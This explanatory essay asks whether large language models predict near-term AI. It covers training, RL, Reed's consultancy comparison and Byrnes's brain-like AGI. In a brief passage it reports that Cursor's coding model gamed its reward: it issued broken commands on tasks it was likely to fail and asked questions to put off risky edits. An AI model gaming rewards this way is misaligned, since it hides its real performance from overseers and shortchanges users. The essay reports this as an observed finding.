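# Are Large Language Models a Good Guide to Near-Term AI, and Which Later Paradigms Could Change the Picture?

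## What the claim says, and the background it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, as do most coding assistants. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), the term can cover any large transformer model (the network design that nearly all LLMs share) that processes language, code, images or commands to other software. This broad sense is the useful one because few leading models now handle only text.

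Because LLMs dominate the field, people who forecast AI tend to expect the AI of the next few years to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as today's LLMs. Whether that expectation is sound depends a good deal on where an LLM's abilities come from.

### Making and using an LLM

If a bakery owner had an LLM run the business, it would have to order flour, set prices, schedule staff and decide how many loaves to bake on a Saturday. What has the model learned that is relevant to this job, and when did it learn it?

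Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, the greater part of it written by people, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store whatever the network learns, so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Over a text of $N$ tokens the program tries to make this quantity small:

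$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly working out which way each weight would have to move to lower it, then moving every weight a little that way. Training uses enormous amounts of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, reports that the smallest model, which has 0.9 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens, or more than five thousand tokens per weight.

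Such a corpus includes recipes, hygiene rules, textbooks on pricing and bakers' complaints on web forums, and a network must learn much about these subjects to predict the text well. So the pretrained model can explain why a sourdough collapsed and produce a plausible rota. But it has never set a price and then seen whether anyone paid it, and it has learned nothing about this particular bakery unless somebody happened to write about it.

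A purely pretrained model is also awkward to talk to because it continues text. A question about the price of croissants may get four more questions in reply, as it might on a forum page. Developers therefore train it further. One way is to write or collect good answers and train the model on them with the same prediction rule. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. The model makes several attempts, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make what the high-scoring attempts did more likely. At first the scores came from human judgements. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a short history of the field, traces this method from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions, to ChatGPT, which brought it to the general public in November 2022. In the bakery example, this stage teaches the model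 what people like to see in an answer about bakeries, which only partly overlaps with what keeps a bakery open.

RL took on a larger role with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which showed that training a model to reason at length before answering could improve its results in mathematics and coding. These subjects suit RL because a computer can check the answers. Developers now build many RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The order of training stages can be hard to get right. The developers of the smallest *K2-Horizon* model followed pretraining with a shorter stage, of about 0.6 trillion tokens, that taught it to handle longer texts. When they then applied mathematics RL, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and RL fails without that variety because it learns by trying different things. They solved this by alternating between mathematics and coding RL for two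 rounds. They then trained separate versions for following instructions and for science, merged the two and refined the result.

A model trained this way can build the bakery a correct cash-flow spreadsheet and keep track of a long problem, but it may have had no practice at running a shop. A developer could train it in a simulated bakery, though the customers would have whatever tastes the developer gave them. Practice in the simulation, or at coding, would help in the real shop only to the extent that it transfers, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another.

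Once the developers release the model, its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. It can get information about this bakery only through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. To let it act, engineers wrap it in code that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness sends the model a description of the situation and a list of tools. The model outputs, say, an order for 40 kilograms of rye flour. The harness places the order, adds the supplier's reply to the context window and calls the model again. A model that runs in such a loop, acting and receiving the results, is an agent.

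Suppose an AI agent is running a bakery, and the rye sells out by ten o'clock on the first Saturday. The sales figures are in the agent's context window, so it orders more rye for the next Saturday. After some weeks the window fills up, and the model writes a summary and continues from that. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on this kind of memory, treats such summaries as working the same way as stored notes. It reports that newer models use both better, although one model, Kimi K2.5, kept applying old notes in situations where they didn't belong. Still, the agent loses the lesson about the rye if its notes are deleted, and the same model running another bakery never had that lesson.

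A year in the shop would change a human manager, and much of that change would not be recorded in any notebook. Researchers use "continual learning" to mean lasting gains of this kind, made while a system is in use, with each gain building on earlier ones. Sample efficiency is a separate measure of how much a learner improves per example or per hour of experience. In the shop, it would affect how many Saturdays the manager needs to get the rye right.

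As of December 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their abilities are uneven. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific report of that name, mentions counting objects and reasoning about physical space among the simple tasks that general-purpose models failed at earlier in the year.

### Where the claim comes from

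In May 2026, much of the argument over AI's future was about AI's ability to do AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Many people infer from forecasts like this one that superintelligence in every other field will follow soon after AI research is fully automated.

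Tom Reed (2026) replied to that inference three days after Clark's essay, in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Reed argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that the material to practise on mostly exists only in the economy, out of reach of a sealed data centre. He writes that today's "LLMs relate to most tasks as McKinsey does to running a company." McKinsey is a management consultancy, and the consultancy comparison means that an LLM gives good advice about a task but may not be able to do it. Reed makes an exception for coding, because the text in the training data is the work itself rather than commentary on it.

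One reader who commented under the essay praised that line and called the essay "an accurate model of LLMs and their near-term successors". But Reed's argument depends on the claim that testing a new learning algorithm takes a great deal of real-world data. The reader thought this reasonable for LLMs but was much less convinced for other kinds of AI, such as the brain-like AGI that the researcher Steven Byrnes expects.

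AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Authors differ on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. Brain-like AGI is Byrnes's term for a future AI that uses learning algorithms similar in kind to those of the human brain.

The comment's claim is limited to LLMs and their near-term successors. If a near-term successor is a system of the next few years that keeps the LLM recipe and improves it, it is not very surprising that a model of LLMs also fits their near-term successors. A forecaster also wants to know whether the AI of the next few years will consist of such successors, and what follows if it does not.

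### Recipe, profile and pace

People who say that LLMs are a good guide to near-term AI may have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) Near-term AI will come from the LLM recipe: prediction of human data, further training, then mostly fixed weights.
- (b) What LLMs do well and badly today predicts what near-term AI will do well and badly.
- (c) Trends measured on LLMs predict the pace of progress, even if the recipe changes.

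The recipe claim (a) can hold while the profile claim (b) fails, although evidence for (a) is easily mistaken for evidence for (b). On one agent benchmark that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* follows over time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024 and Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in July 2026. Both are LLMs, so a prediction in 2024 that the recipe would last was right, but a prediction that LLM agents would go on failing half of such tasks was wrong in under two years. Similarly, a bakery owner in 2028 might use an LLM that runs the shop well because its developers had by then trained it on the records of a thousand real shops.

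The profile claim can also remain true after the recipe claim stops being true. A laboratory might replace gradient descent with a quite different learning rule but keep training on the same web pages. Reed argues that a better learner makes no progress on a task if it has no relevant data. If that is right, the new system would have the same weakness as the old one: it could talk very well about bakeries but would run them badly. So it matters a lot whether a given weakness of LLMs comes from their data or their algorithm, because we should expect a change of algorithm to remove only the weaknesses that the algorithm causes.

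The pace claim (c) is the strangest of the three, because it uses LLM trends to predict the progress of systems that are not LLMs. Its clearest defence is Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which offers two reasons. First, a new paradigm might arrive soon enough to cause no great delay. Second, laboratories will look for one when LLMs stop improving, so progress will most likely resume from where LLMs got stuck, at about the same rate. On this view, the bakery manager of 2031 might not be an LLM or have any of an LLM's quirks, but could still arrive at roughly the date extrapolated from LLM results. In that case, claims (a) and (b) would have failed, but (c) would have held.

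Steven Byrnes (2025) takes the opposite combination of views in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI (one example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help) and does not believe LLMs will ever clear it. In the meantime, Byrnes expects LLMs to get better, cheaper and far more widespread. On this view, the recipe claim holds until a different learning algorithm works, but the pace claim fails. Once such an algorithm works, Byrnes writes, the familiar curves of performance against computing power are "just irrelevant". As evidence, Byrnes cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which transformers and an older network design, the LSTM, trace different curves.

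That comparison shows that a curve is specific to an algorithm, but it does not settle the dispute with Astral Codex Ten, which is about progress per year rather than per unit of computing power. Two designs with quite different curves can still produce smooth progress over the years if developers switch when the newer design matches the older one. To break that trend, a new paradigm would have to start far above the level LLMs had reached. Byrnes expects this, for reasons based on the brain rather than on LSTMs. The opposing assumption, that a new paradigm starts about where the old one stopped, is a guess from past cases, and it is doubtful that any of those was as large as the change Byrnes has in mind.

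### What counts as a new paradigm

The claim depends on what "paradigm" means, and people use the word loosely. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmark discoveries on the way to modern LLMs runs from the first neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chatbots (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). If each of these is a new paradigm, another will arrive soon, and it may not change much.

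A stricter definition is that a paradigm is a basic recipe for building AI, which specifies what the system learns from, the rule by which it learns, and when it learns. An LLM learns before release, mostly from text that people made, first by predicting that text with gradient descent and then by reward. The transformer was a better network for the same recipe. Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes describes it, would change all three parts, since it would start from random weights and learn from its own experience for as long as it ran, using an algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. Other proposals mainly change what the system learns from. They would train it on video or interaction to give it a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. For example, a bakery manager with a good world model could predict how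 adding twenty cents to the price of a loaf would affect the queue.

RL is harder to classify. It added a new source of learning (scores) and a new rule (reward), so under a literal reading of the test it looks like a change of paradigm. It can still be counted as part of the LLM recipe because it has built on abilities that pretraining had already supplied. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the power of LLMs comes "almost entirely" from imitating human text. But according to heise online's account of the 2026 safety report, improvements increasingly come from training after pretraining. If that continued until RL supplied most of a model's skill, the field would have left the LLM recipe, even if nobody had announced a new one.

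In a borderline case, the bakery's LLM has its weights updated every night. A program gathers the day's decisions, scores them by sales, waste and complaints, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and puts the new version to work in the morning. The learning rule is the same, but the system now keeps learning after it is deployed, though only in batches. What it learns from also changes slightly, as each update adds one day's trade to the trillions of tokens it was already trained on.

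Something close to this exists, for code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of its users. One round collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the result on a set of tests and releases it. A round takes about five hours. In a comparison of versions, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also found ways to earn reward that its developers had not intended. They had been throwing out examples in which it issued a broken command, and it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it took to asking clarifying questions in order to put off risky edits, because code it had not written could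 not count against it. (A bakery manager scored on complaints might discover the merits of baking very little.)

This is still an improved LLM. The gains are small refinements added to a great deal of ordinary pretraining. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, a later version starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. That verdict would change if the updates accumulated, so that after a year the bakery model had learned most of its skill from the shop, with each month's learning building on the last. It would then be learning from a different source and at a different time, and "LLM" would describe little more than its starting point. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes makes the related point that the continual learning in such a system would come from the code that assembles the data and runs gradient descent in a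 loop, not from the imitation of text that produced the LLM. Byrnes leaves open whether such a system could work.

A second case changes the learning rule rather than the time of learning. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports an experiment in which Jiajun Fan's team gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers and the means of running itself. The model identified an internal direction that separated the answers it had finished from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that direction by a direct edit, without gradient descent. Its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 points. This is a new way to change a network, but the edit addressed a tendency to leave answers unfinished, and the mathematics in the finished answers came from the model's earlier training. So this too is an LLM, with one fault repaired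 by an unusual method.

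## The consultancy comparison: advising on a task and doing it

When Reed compares LLMs to McKinsey, the comparison rests on an argument about training data. It has three premises:

1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. For most tasks, the text that LLMs train on describes the task, comments on it or gives advice about it. It does not record the steps of someone doing it.
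3. A model that learns to predict descriptions and advice gets good at producing descriptions and advice, which is a different skill from doing the task.

If all three hold, an LLM should advise on most tasks better than it performs them. Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess, and supports it with examples rather than measurements. (In a narration recorded in August 2026, Reed also softened the comparison a little, to "kind of like McKinsey".)

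One example is Dominion, a card game in which players buy cards to build a deck as they play. Players have written a lot of strategy advice online, and Claude writes well about the game, but according to Reed it isn't great at playing it. Reed's explanation is that training aimed for "advice that looks good" rather than a strategy that wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing games, and Reed compares training LLMs on most tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead. The analogy is imperfect, since the web also holds huge numbers of chess games written out move by move.

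Commentary makes poor training material partly because it omits detail. According to *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), concepts are often too abstract and too short on detail to convey a strategy that someone could execute. The same paper tests described strategies against several replies by the opponent, because games against a fixed set of opponents can miss failures in parts of a strategy they never reach. The quality of advice is also hard to judge by reading it. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), an LLM judge gave chess commentary written by LLMs near-perfect marks for relevance and completeness, so the researchers built a second judge that checks claims about the position with a chess engine. Where nobody has run such a check, it may be too generous to call LLMs "good at advice".

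Reed says there is no GitHub for closing a Series B. GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code and the history of every change to it, and a Series B is a start-up's second large round of venture funding. Founders write blog posts about pitching to investors, but they don't publish the questions and replies from forty meetings along with a note of who then invested. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, coding models would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data, and argues that most other tasks are in that position today.

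Halawi, Sarmasi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dominion* that the website Dominion Online has saved logs of more than two million games. Each log lists every card that each player drew, played and bought, so a developer who wanted an LLM to play Dominion well would have plenty to train it on. The second premise covers both tasks whose records exist but are not in the training text and tasks that nobody ever recorded, and the two call for different remedies.

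### Predicting the guide and winning the game

The third premise has a mathematical core. Pretraining minimises the prediction loss $L$ given earlier, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token that the writer of the text in fact put next. Doing a task well is a different problem. Let $s_t$ be the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken there and $r$ the reward, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy, meaning the rule by which a model with weights $\theta$ chooses actions. The aim is then to make the expected total reward large:

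$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In pretraining, the model does well by matching a sequence that people produced, but in the task its own actions help produce the sequence, and it does well if the outcome is good.

Suppose a card game has two openings, Gold and Market. Gold wins 40% of the time and Market wins 60%, but every strategy guide recommends Gold, because the first good player liked it and the rest copied. A perfect predictor of these guides will complete "the best opening is" with Gold, with probability 1 and a loss of zero. A model that had learned that Market wins more often, and gave Gold a probability of only 0.1, would have a loss of 2.3 at that word, so pretraining would push it back towards the guides' mistake.

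Now take a learner that plays the game and opens with Gold a fraction $q$ of the time. Its expected reward, counting a win as 1, is

$$J(q) = 0.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.2q$$

which is highest when $q$ is zero. After a hundred games with each opening it would have about 40 wins with Gold and 60 with Market, and that difference is nearly three times its standard error. The learner needs no guide, and no idea why Market is better.

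The belief that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand is a real case of a shared mistake. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on LLMs in business strategy, uses it to show how a model can favour what people say most often over what is true. The paper adds that training on human judgements reduces such errors. That works when the judges know the belief is false, but judges who learned the card game from the same guides would reward Gold too.

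The toy game also shows two limits of Reed's argument. First, practice finds the better opening only if the learner tries it. A learner that starts as the perfect predictor opens with Gold every time, so it never sees Market win. If it starts at $q = 0.95$, it sees Market occasionally, but in the simplest form of RL the average push on the policy is proportional to $q(1-q)$, about a fifth of what it would be at $q = 0.5$. Halawi and colleagues saw something similar in Dominion, where they trained a small network on about 7,000 games against itself, which took 45 minutes on one graphics card. The network beat a simple strategy called Big Money in 912 games out of 1,000. But against the "engine", a well-known combination of cards, it won 418 and lost 558, and it started buying cards that lowered its score. They suspect that it had never explored that combination in training, though anyone who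 had read a strategy guide would have heard of it.

Second, prediction can go beyond shared advice if the data include results. Suppose a site logs 1,000 games, and 950 of the players open with Gold, as the guides recommend. They win 380 games, and the 50 who open with Market win 30. A model trained to imitate the winners will still open with Gold 93% of the time, because 380 of the 410 winners did. A model trained to predict the result from the opening will give Gold a 40% chance of winning and Market 60%, so anyone who asks it about both openings will learn which to play. The same learning rule can therefore correct the guides' mistake when it is trained on game records and someone asks it to compare the openings.

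Training on strong players' records can work even when the model simply imitates them. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, trained LLMs of 7 to 9 billion weights on a million moves from each of three difficult games. In two of the games, the models came close to the specialised programs that had produced the moves. In Japanese mahjong, where the moves came from human experts, they matched a very strong program. The exception was the farmer's role in DouDizhu, a game in which two "farmers" play together against a landlord. The models played this role well below the level of the program that had produced the moves. Wang and colleagues had kept all the winning side's moves, and they suspect that these included many by farmers who had played badly and won because of their partners.

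### Knowing the move and making it

In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested whether LLMs that can recommend a good first move in Chinese chess can also win the game. They had 12 LLMs play against a strong engine from 119 endgames in which the LLM's side could force checkmate. When the models could see the board after every move, they began with the engine's preferred move in 26.1% of games, compared with 3.3% for a random legal move. But they won only 13.9% of the games they began that way. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the preferred first move in 45.1% of its games and won 22.1% of them overall. GPT-5.5 chose it in 42.9% and won 9.0% overall.

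This looks like the consultancy comparison in miniature, but some of the gap is plain arithmetic. The median position needs five moves from the attacker. If a model that has found the first move finds each of the other four with probability 0.61, and any slip is fatal, it will win about 14% of the time. Such a model need not have any special weakness at acting. It gives fairly good advice, and the game requires it to be right five times in a row. (A consultant who was right about 61% of a bakery's decisions would write an interesting report and could still close the bakery.)

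The rest of the gap has more to do with the opponent. The models could test a line of play on a copy of the board, but they had to supply the opponent's replies themselves. In 49.3% of the cases that Chai and colleagues could compare, the engine's actual reply differed from the one the model had supplied.

In other experiments, models more literally fail to act on what they have worked out. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma2, a family of open models from Google, a row of buttons that paid out random amounts, with some paying more on average than others. They asked the 27-billion-weight version to use a standard formula that favours buttons with a high average payout and those it has rarely tried. Its calculation picked out the right button in 87% of cases. But when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time,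 and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, saw much the same in a small open model that had to fetch a key and get through a door in a grid of cells. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but walked into it anyway. The researchers also decoded an estimate of the model's position from its internal activity and inferred from its choices which positions it preferred. They calculated how much worse its action was than the best action given that estimate and those preferences. Letting the model reason before acting cut this loss from 0.47 to 0.27.

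Reed's premises don't explain these results. The lack of records of performance can't be the only problem when the right answer is already in the model's own output or can be read from its activity. But both experiments used small models, and Gemma2 dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

One objection to Reed is that RL gives LLMs practice, so a description of pretraining no longer describes them. The same experiments support this objection. Reed mentions that LLMs lose at tic-tac-toe as a sign of how uneven they are. Schmied and colleagues used RL to train the smallest Gemma2 model at tic-tac-toe, and its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. Against a search program that plays perfectly, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average.

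Reed can accept all of this, since the first premise implies that a model gets good at what it has the chance to practise. But the conclusion then applies to fewer tasks, only those with neither records to imitate nor an RL environment to practise in, and developers keep building environments. How many tasks remain depends on whether practice at one task helps with others, and on whether a simulated market can stand in for a real one, which Reed doubts.

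The newest models make the first premise harder to hold in its strict form. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, on an obscure card game called Earthborne Rangers. Giving models an experienced player's strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, though a later guide with explicit steps helped more. The models fitted the comparison well at that point, because they had the advice and still couldn't carry it out. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, however, leading models have averaged above the median human, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, even though the internet has little useful advice on this version of the game. Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card that earlier models had used without seeing its potential, which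 is like finding Market in the toy game without a guide. Epoch AI has since banned the card.

Results are similar for Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck during play, as in Dominion. Epoch AI reports that leading models could barely beat it some months earlier and now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, though at most 20% at the hardest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution in unfamiliar puzzle games. So if skill needs practice, it evidently doesn't always need much practice at the same task. But these are all games, with fixed rules and a score that arrives within hours. Running a bakery offers neither, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the result carries over.

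### Tasks whose material is text

Reed's exception for coding is part of a wider exception for tasks that people carry out in text. A model does a programmer's work when it predicts the next line of a program, but it does not govern when it predicts the next line of a president's biography. Even for coding, Reed concedes that the record is incomplete, which is one reason companies could not yet hire a coding agent outright as a software engineer when the essay appeared. In a footnote, Reed extends the exception to some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer and see the results directly.

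Whether a task is done in text is a poor guide to whether LLMs can do it well, because it leaves out how the work is checked. Mathematicians publish their finished proofs but not the failed attempts before them, so the public record shows rather little of how they work. That has mattered less than one might expect, because a computer can check an answer or a formal proof at once. RL can therefore supply the practice that the record lacks, and mathematics has become one of the strongest subjects for LLMs. Programming has both a rich record and tests that run in seconds.

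Contract drafting is harder to place. The product is text, and there are many contracts to learn from. But a flaw in a liability clause may not show until a lawsuit six years later, and the marked-up drafts that show why a clause is worded as it is stay in the lawyers' files. A model can learn what contracts look like from the public record, but it can learn much less about which ones protected the people who signed them.

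Tax work, which also consists almost entirely of documents, gives some idea of the difficulty. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and the agents must also notice issues that the client has missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. Passing requires 95% of the points on a marking scheme, so a failed attempt may be mostly right. But a mostly right tax return is advice rather than finished work, because somebody still has to find the error before filing it.

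Negotiation also happens in words, often entirely by email, yet Reed lists it with winning a knife fight among the things for which there is no GitHub. That seems right, because a negotiator has to deal with a person who is trying to hide their limits and priorities. A model that rehearses both sides of the conversation has to invent that person's replies, just as the models in Chinese chess had to invent their opponent's.

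Selling has the same hidden counterpart, but the results come back quickly and firms record them. A company that sells software by phone may have years of recorded calls and a database of who bought. As with Dominion, the records exist, but somebody other than the AI developer owns them. Cursor's training on its users' reactions suggests how a company could use such records.

Surgery is the clearest case for Reed. Textbooks describe an operation, but the skill lies in the surgeon's hands and feel for tissue. Only part of the job, such as deciding whether to operate, is handled through written notes, and the result of that decision may take months to appear in a hospital's records.

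If we sort these jobs by whether they consist of text, contract drafting belongs with programming and selling is somewhere in between. Sorting them by how quickly and easily a result comes back moves selling closer to programming and contract drafting further away. The second ordering is probably the better guide to where LLMs will improve soonest, because RL requires a score but doesn't particularly require the task to be written down.

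### What a manager has that a consultant lacks

A consultancy that spends three weeks at the bakery and leaves a report still lacks several things that the owner has. An LLM agent lacks some of them too.

| What the owner has | The consultancy | An LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from results | Usually leaves before most of them arrive | Has none of its own from pretraining. Developers can supply it through RL, and the harness can supply it in use. |
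| Local knowledge | Collects some through interviews | Starts with almost none. It can read the bakery's files, but not what nobody wrote down. |
| Time in the post | A few weeks | Can stay for years, but with fixed weights, so that what it gains must fit in notes and the context window. |
| Responsibility | Risks its fee and its reputation | Loses nothing if the bakery fails. A person or a company has to answer for it. |

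The first two are largely matters of engineering and access. An agent that orders the flour and sees the sales figures is already doing part of a manager's job, so the comparison fits a chatbot better than it fits an agent. But agents don't necessarily do the whole job well. The best pass rate that Snorkel AI lists for Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, is 38.2%. Developers can only partly supply time in the post while the model's weights stay fixed. They can't supply responsibility and can only assign it to someone else.

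Even if consultants often improve the firms they advise, the improvement comes through managers who carry out the advice, notice which parts don't suit the firm and quietly drop them. Reed's comparison also implies that a manager with an LLM should do better than the same manager without one. In a footnote about drones, Reed expects that current AI could help people design them better and faster, but doubts that even a much later Claude could design a superior drone from start to finish without hearing from someone at the front or seeing its first prototypes crash. Help of this kind could change an economy a great deal, but under Reed's comparison the benefit still depends on the manager.

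Ted Chiang's 2023 New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, also compares AI to a consultancy, but otherwise has little in common with Reed's argument. Chiang chooses McKinsey because executives can escape accountability for unpopular decisions by saying that the consultants recommended them. He fears that corporations will use AI to pursue shareholder value at the expense of workers and the environment. His concern is with the people who use AI, and it would be just as serious if the AI were an excellent manager.

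Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, suggested in 2024 that users treat AI as an endlessly patient new co-worker who comes highly recommended but forgets everything with each new conversation. This co-worker may be perfectly able to do the job, and good notes would help a lot with the forgetting. Reed's consultant lacks the experience of running a company, which a better memory would not supply.

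Byrnes's analogy in *Foom & Doom 1* is the closest to Reed's and the most pessimistic about LLMs. Byrnes writes that if humans were like current AIs, they could do some narrow parts of founding and running a company, but other intelligent beings, perhaps angels, would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. Humans don't need that help, and Byrnes concludes that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm. Reed blames the data, so on Reed's view an LLM with enough practice at running companies could learn to run one. If an LLM trained on the full records and results of a hundred thousand companies still needed a person to tell it what to do next, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view.

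## Does practice on one task carry over to others?

Developers do not have the records and results of a hundred thousand companies, but they can build tasks, let a model practise on them with RL, and hope that it also improves at work they have built no tasks for. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how practice changes the model.

### One round of practice

Suppose the task is to work out how much flour a bakery needs for 240 loaves at 550 grams each. The answer is 132 kilograms, and a computer can check it. The model attempts the problem four times, and because it picks its tokens with some randomness, the attempts differ. One arrives at 132 and scores 1. The other three go wrong and score 0. The training program then gives each attempt an advantage, which compares its score $r_i$ with the scores of the whole group:

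$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Finally, the program moves the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

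where $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is one of the $G$ attempts and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four had been right, each of them would have had only +0.58, so a rare success gets a bigger push than a common one. If all four score the same, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing.

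This is a simplified form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it with 512 mathematics problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million attempts over 200 steps.

The score applies to the whole attempt and doesn't show which parts helped, so training makes every part of a high-scoring attempt more likely, including the multiplication, the check on the units, and the habit of putting the answer on the last line. Checking units might also help with invoices, but learning one grader's preferred layout probably won't. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mainly taught formatting. When the researchers continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they count as a modest gain in reasoning.

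### What the practice costs

Checking a sum takes one line of code, but most work is much harder to grade. Mechanize, a company that makes software-engineering tasks for AI laboratories, says in an account for job applicants that one engineer owns each task from start to finish and spends about a week on it. The engineer looks for something that current coding agents do badly, writes a prompt, and builds a grader from automated tests and a list of points for an LLM to check.

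Most of the week goes to checking whether the grader is fair. In one unfair task that Mechanize describes, the prompt told the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed the work there, but the grader checked only the original and gave the model zero. Mechanize wants failures that reveal something about the model, such as ignoring the existing code's conventions.

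Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000. They also cite Mechanize's estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy. A task needs a grader that is hard to cheat and the right level of difficulty. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 8 attempts includes a success only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73%. For this reason, several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%.

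One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not that hard, and that the main difficulty was managing them and checking their work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs also builds environments, is more concerned about the supply of experts. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. This work requires people who are very good at such attacks, and McIntyre says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that few are available to hire. He warns that developers who rush will "just produce slop".

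### One patch at a time

Reed thinks AI now progresses the way Mechanize describes, with an engineer spending a week fixing one observed failure before someone has to find the next. Reed argues that if RL generalised well, developers would not need so many fixes, and after more than a year of heavy RL they would have publicly shown some evidence of that generalisation.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, draws a similar conclusion from what laboratories buy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might use, so a laboratory that expected its models to learn on the job soon would have little reason to drill them in Excel. But Patel also mentions a good reply, that it's cheaper to teach a model Excel once than to have it learn Excel again for every customer. Buying training in common software would therefore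 make sense whether or not the models generalise well, so purchases of training in obscure skills are better evidence of how well they generalise.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, answered this argument in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks RL is repeating the history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression. RL began with mathematics contests, then added code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei says developers build RL environments for the same reason they once collected text, "because we want to generalize", and don't intend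 to cover every skill.

Reed knew this reply and was unconvinced, because it is an analogy with pretraining rather than evidence about RL. The analogy also leaves out the work of building a broad set of RL tasks. OpenAI only had to download GPT-2's broad training data, which already existed. At Mechanize's pace, one engineer would need most of a decade to build a few hundred RL tasks.

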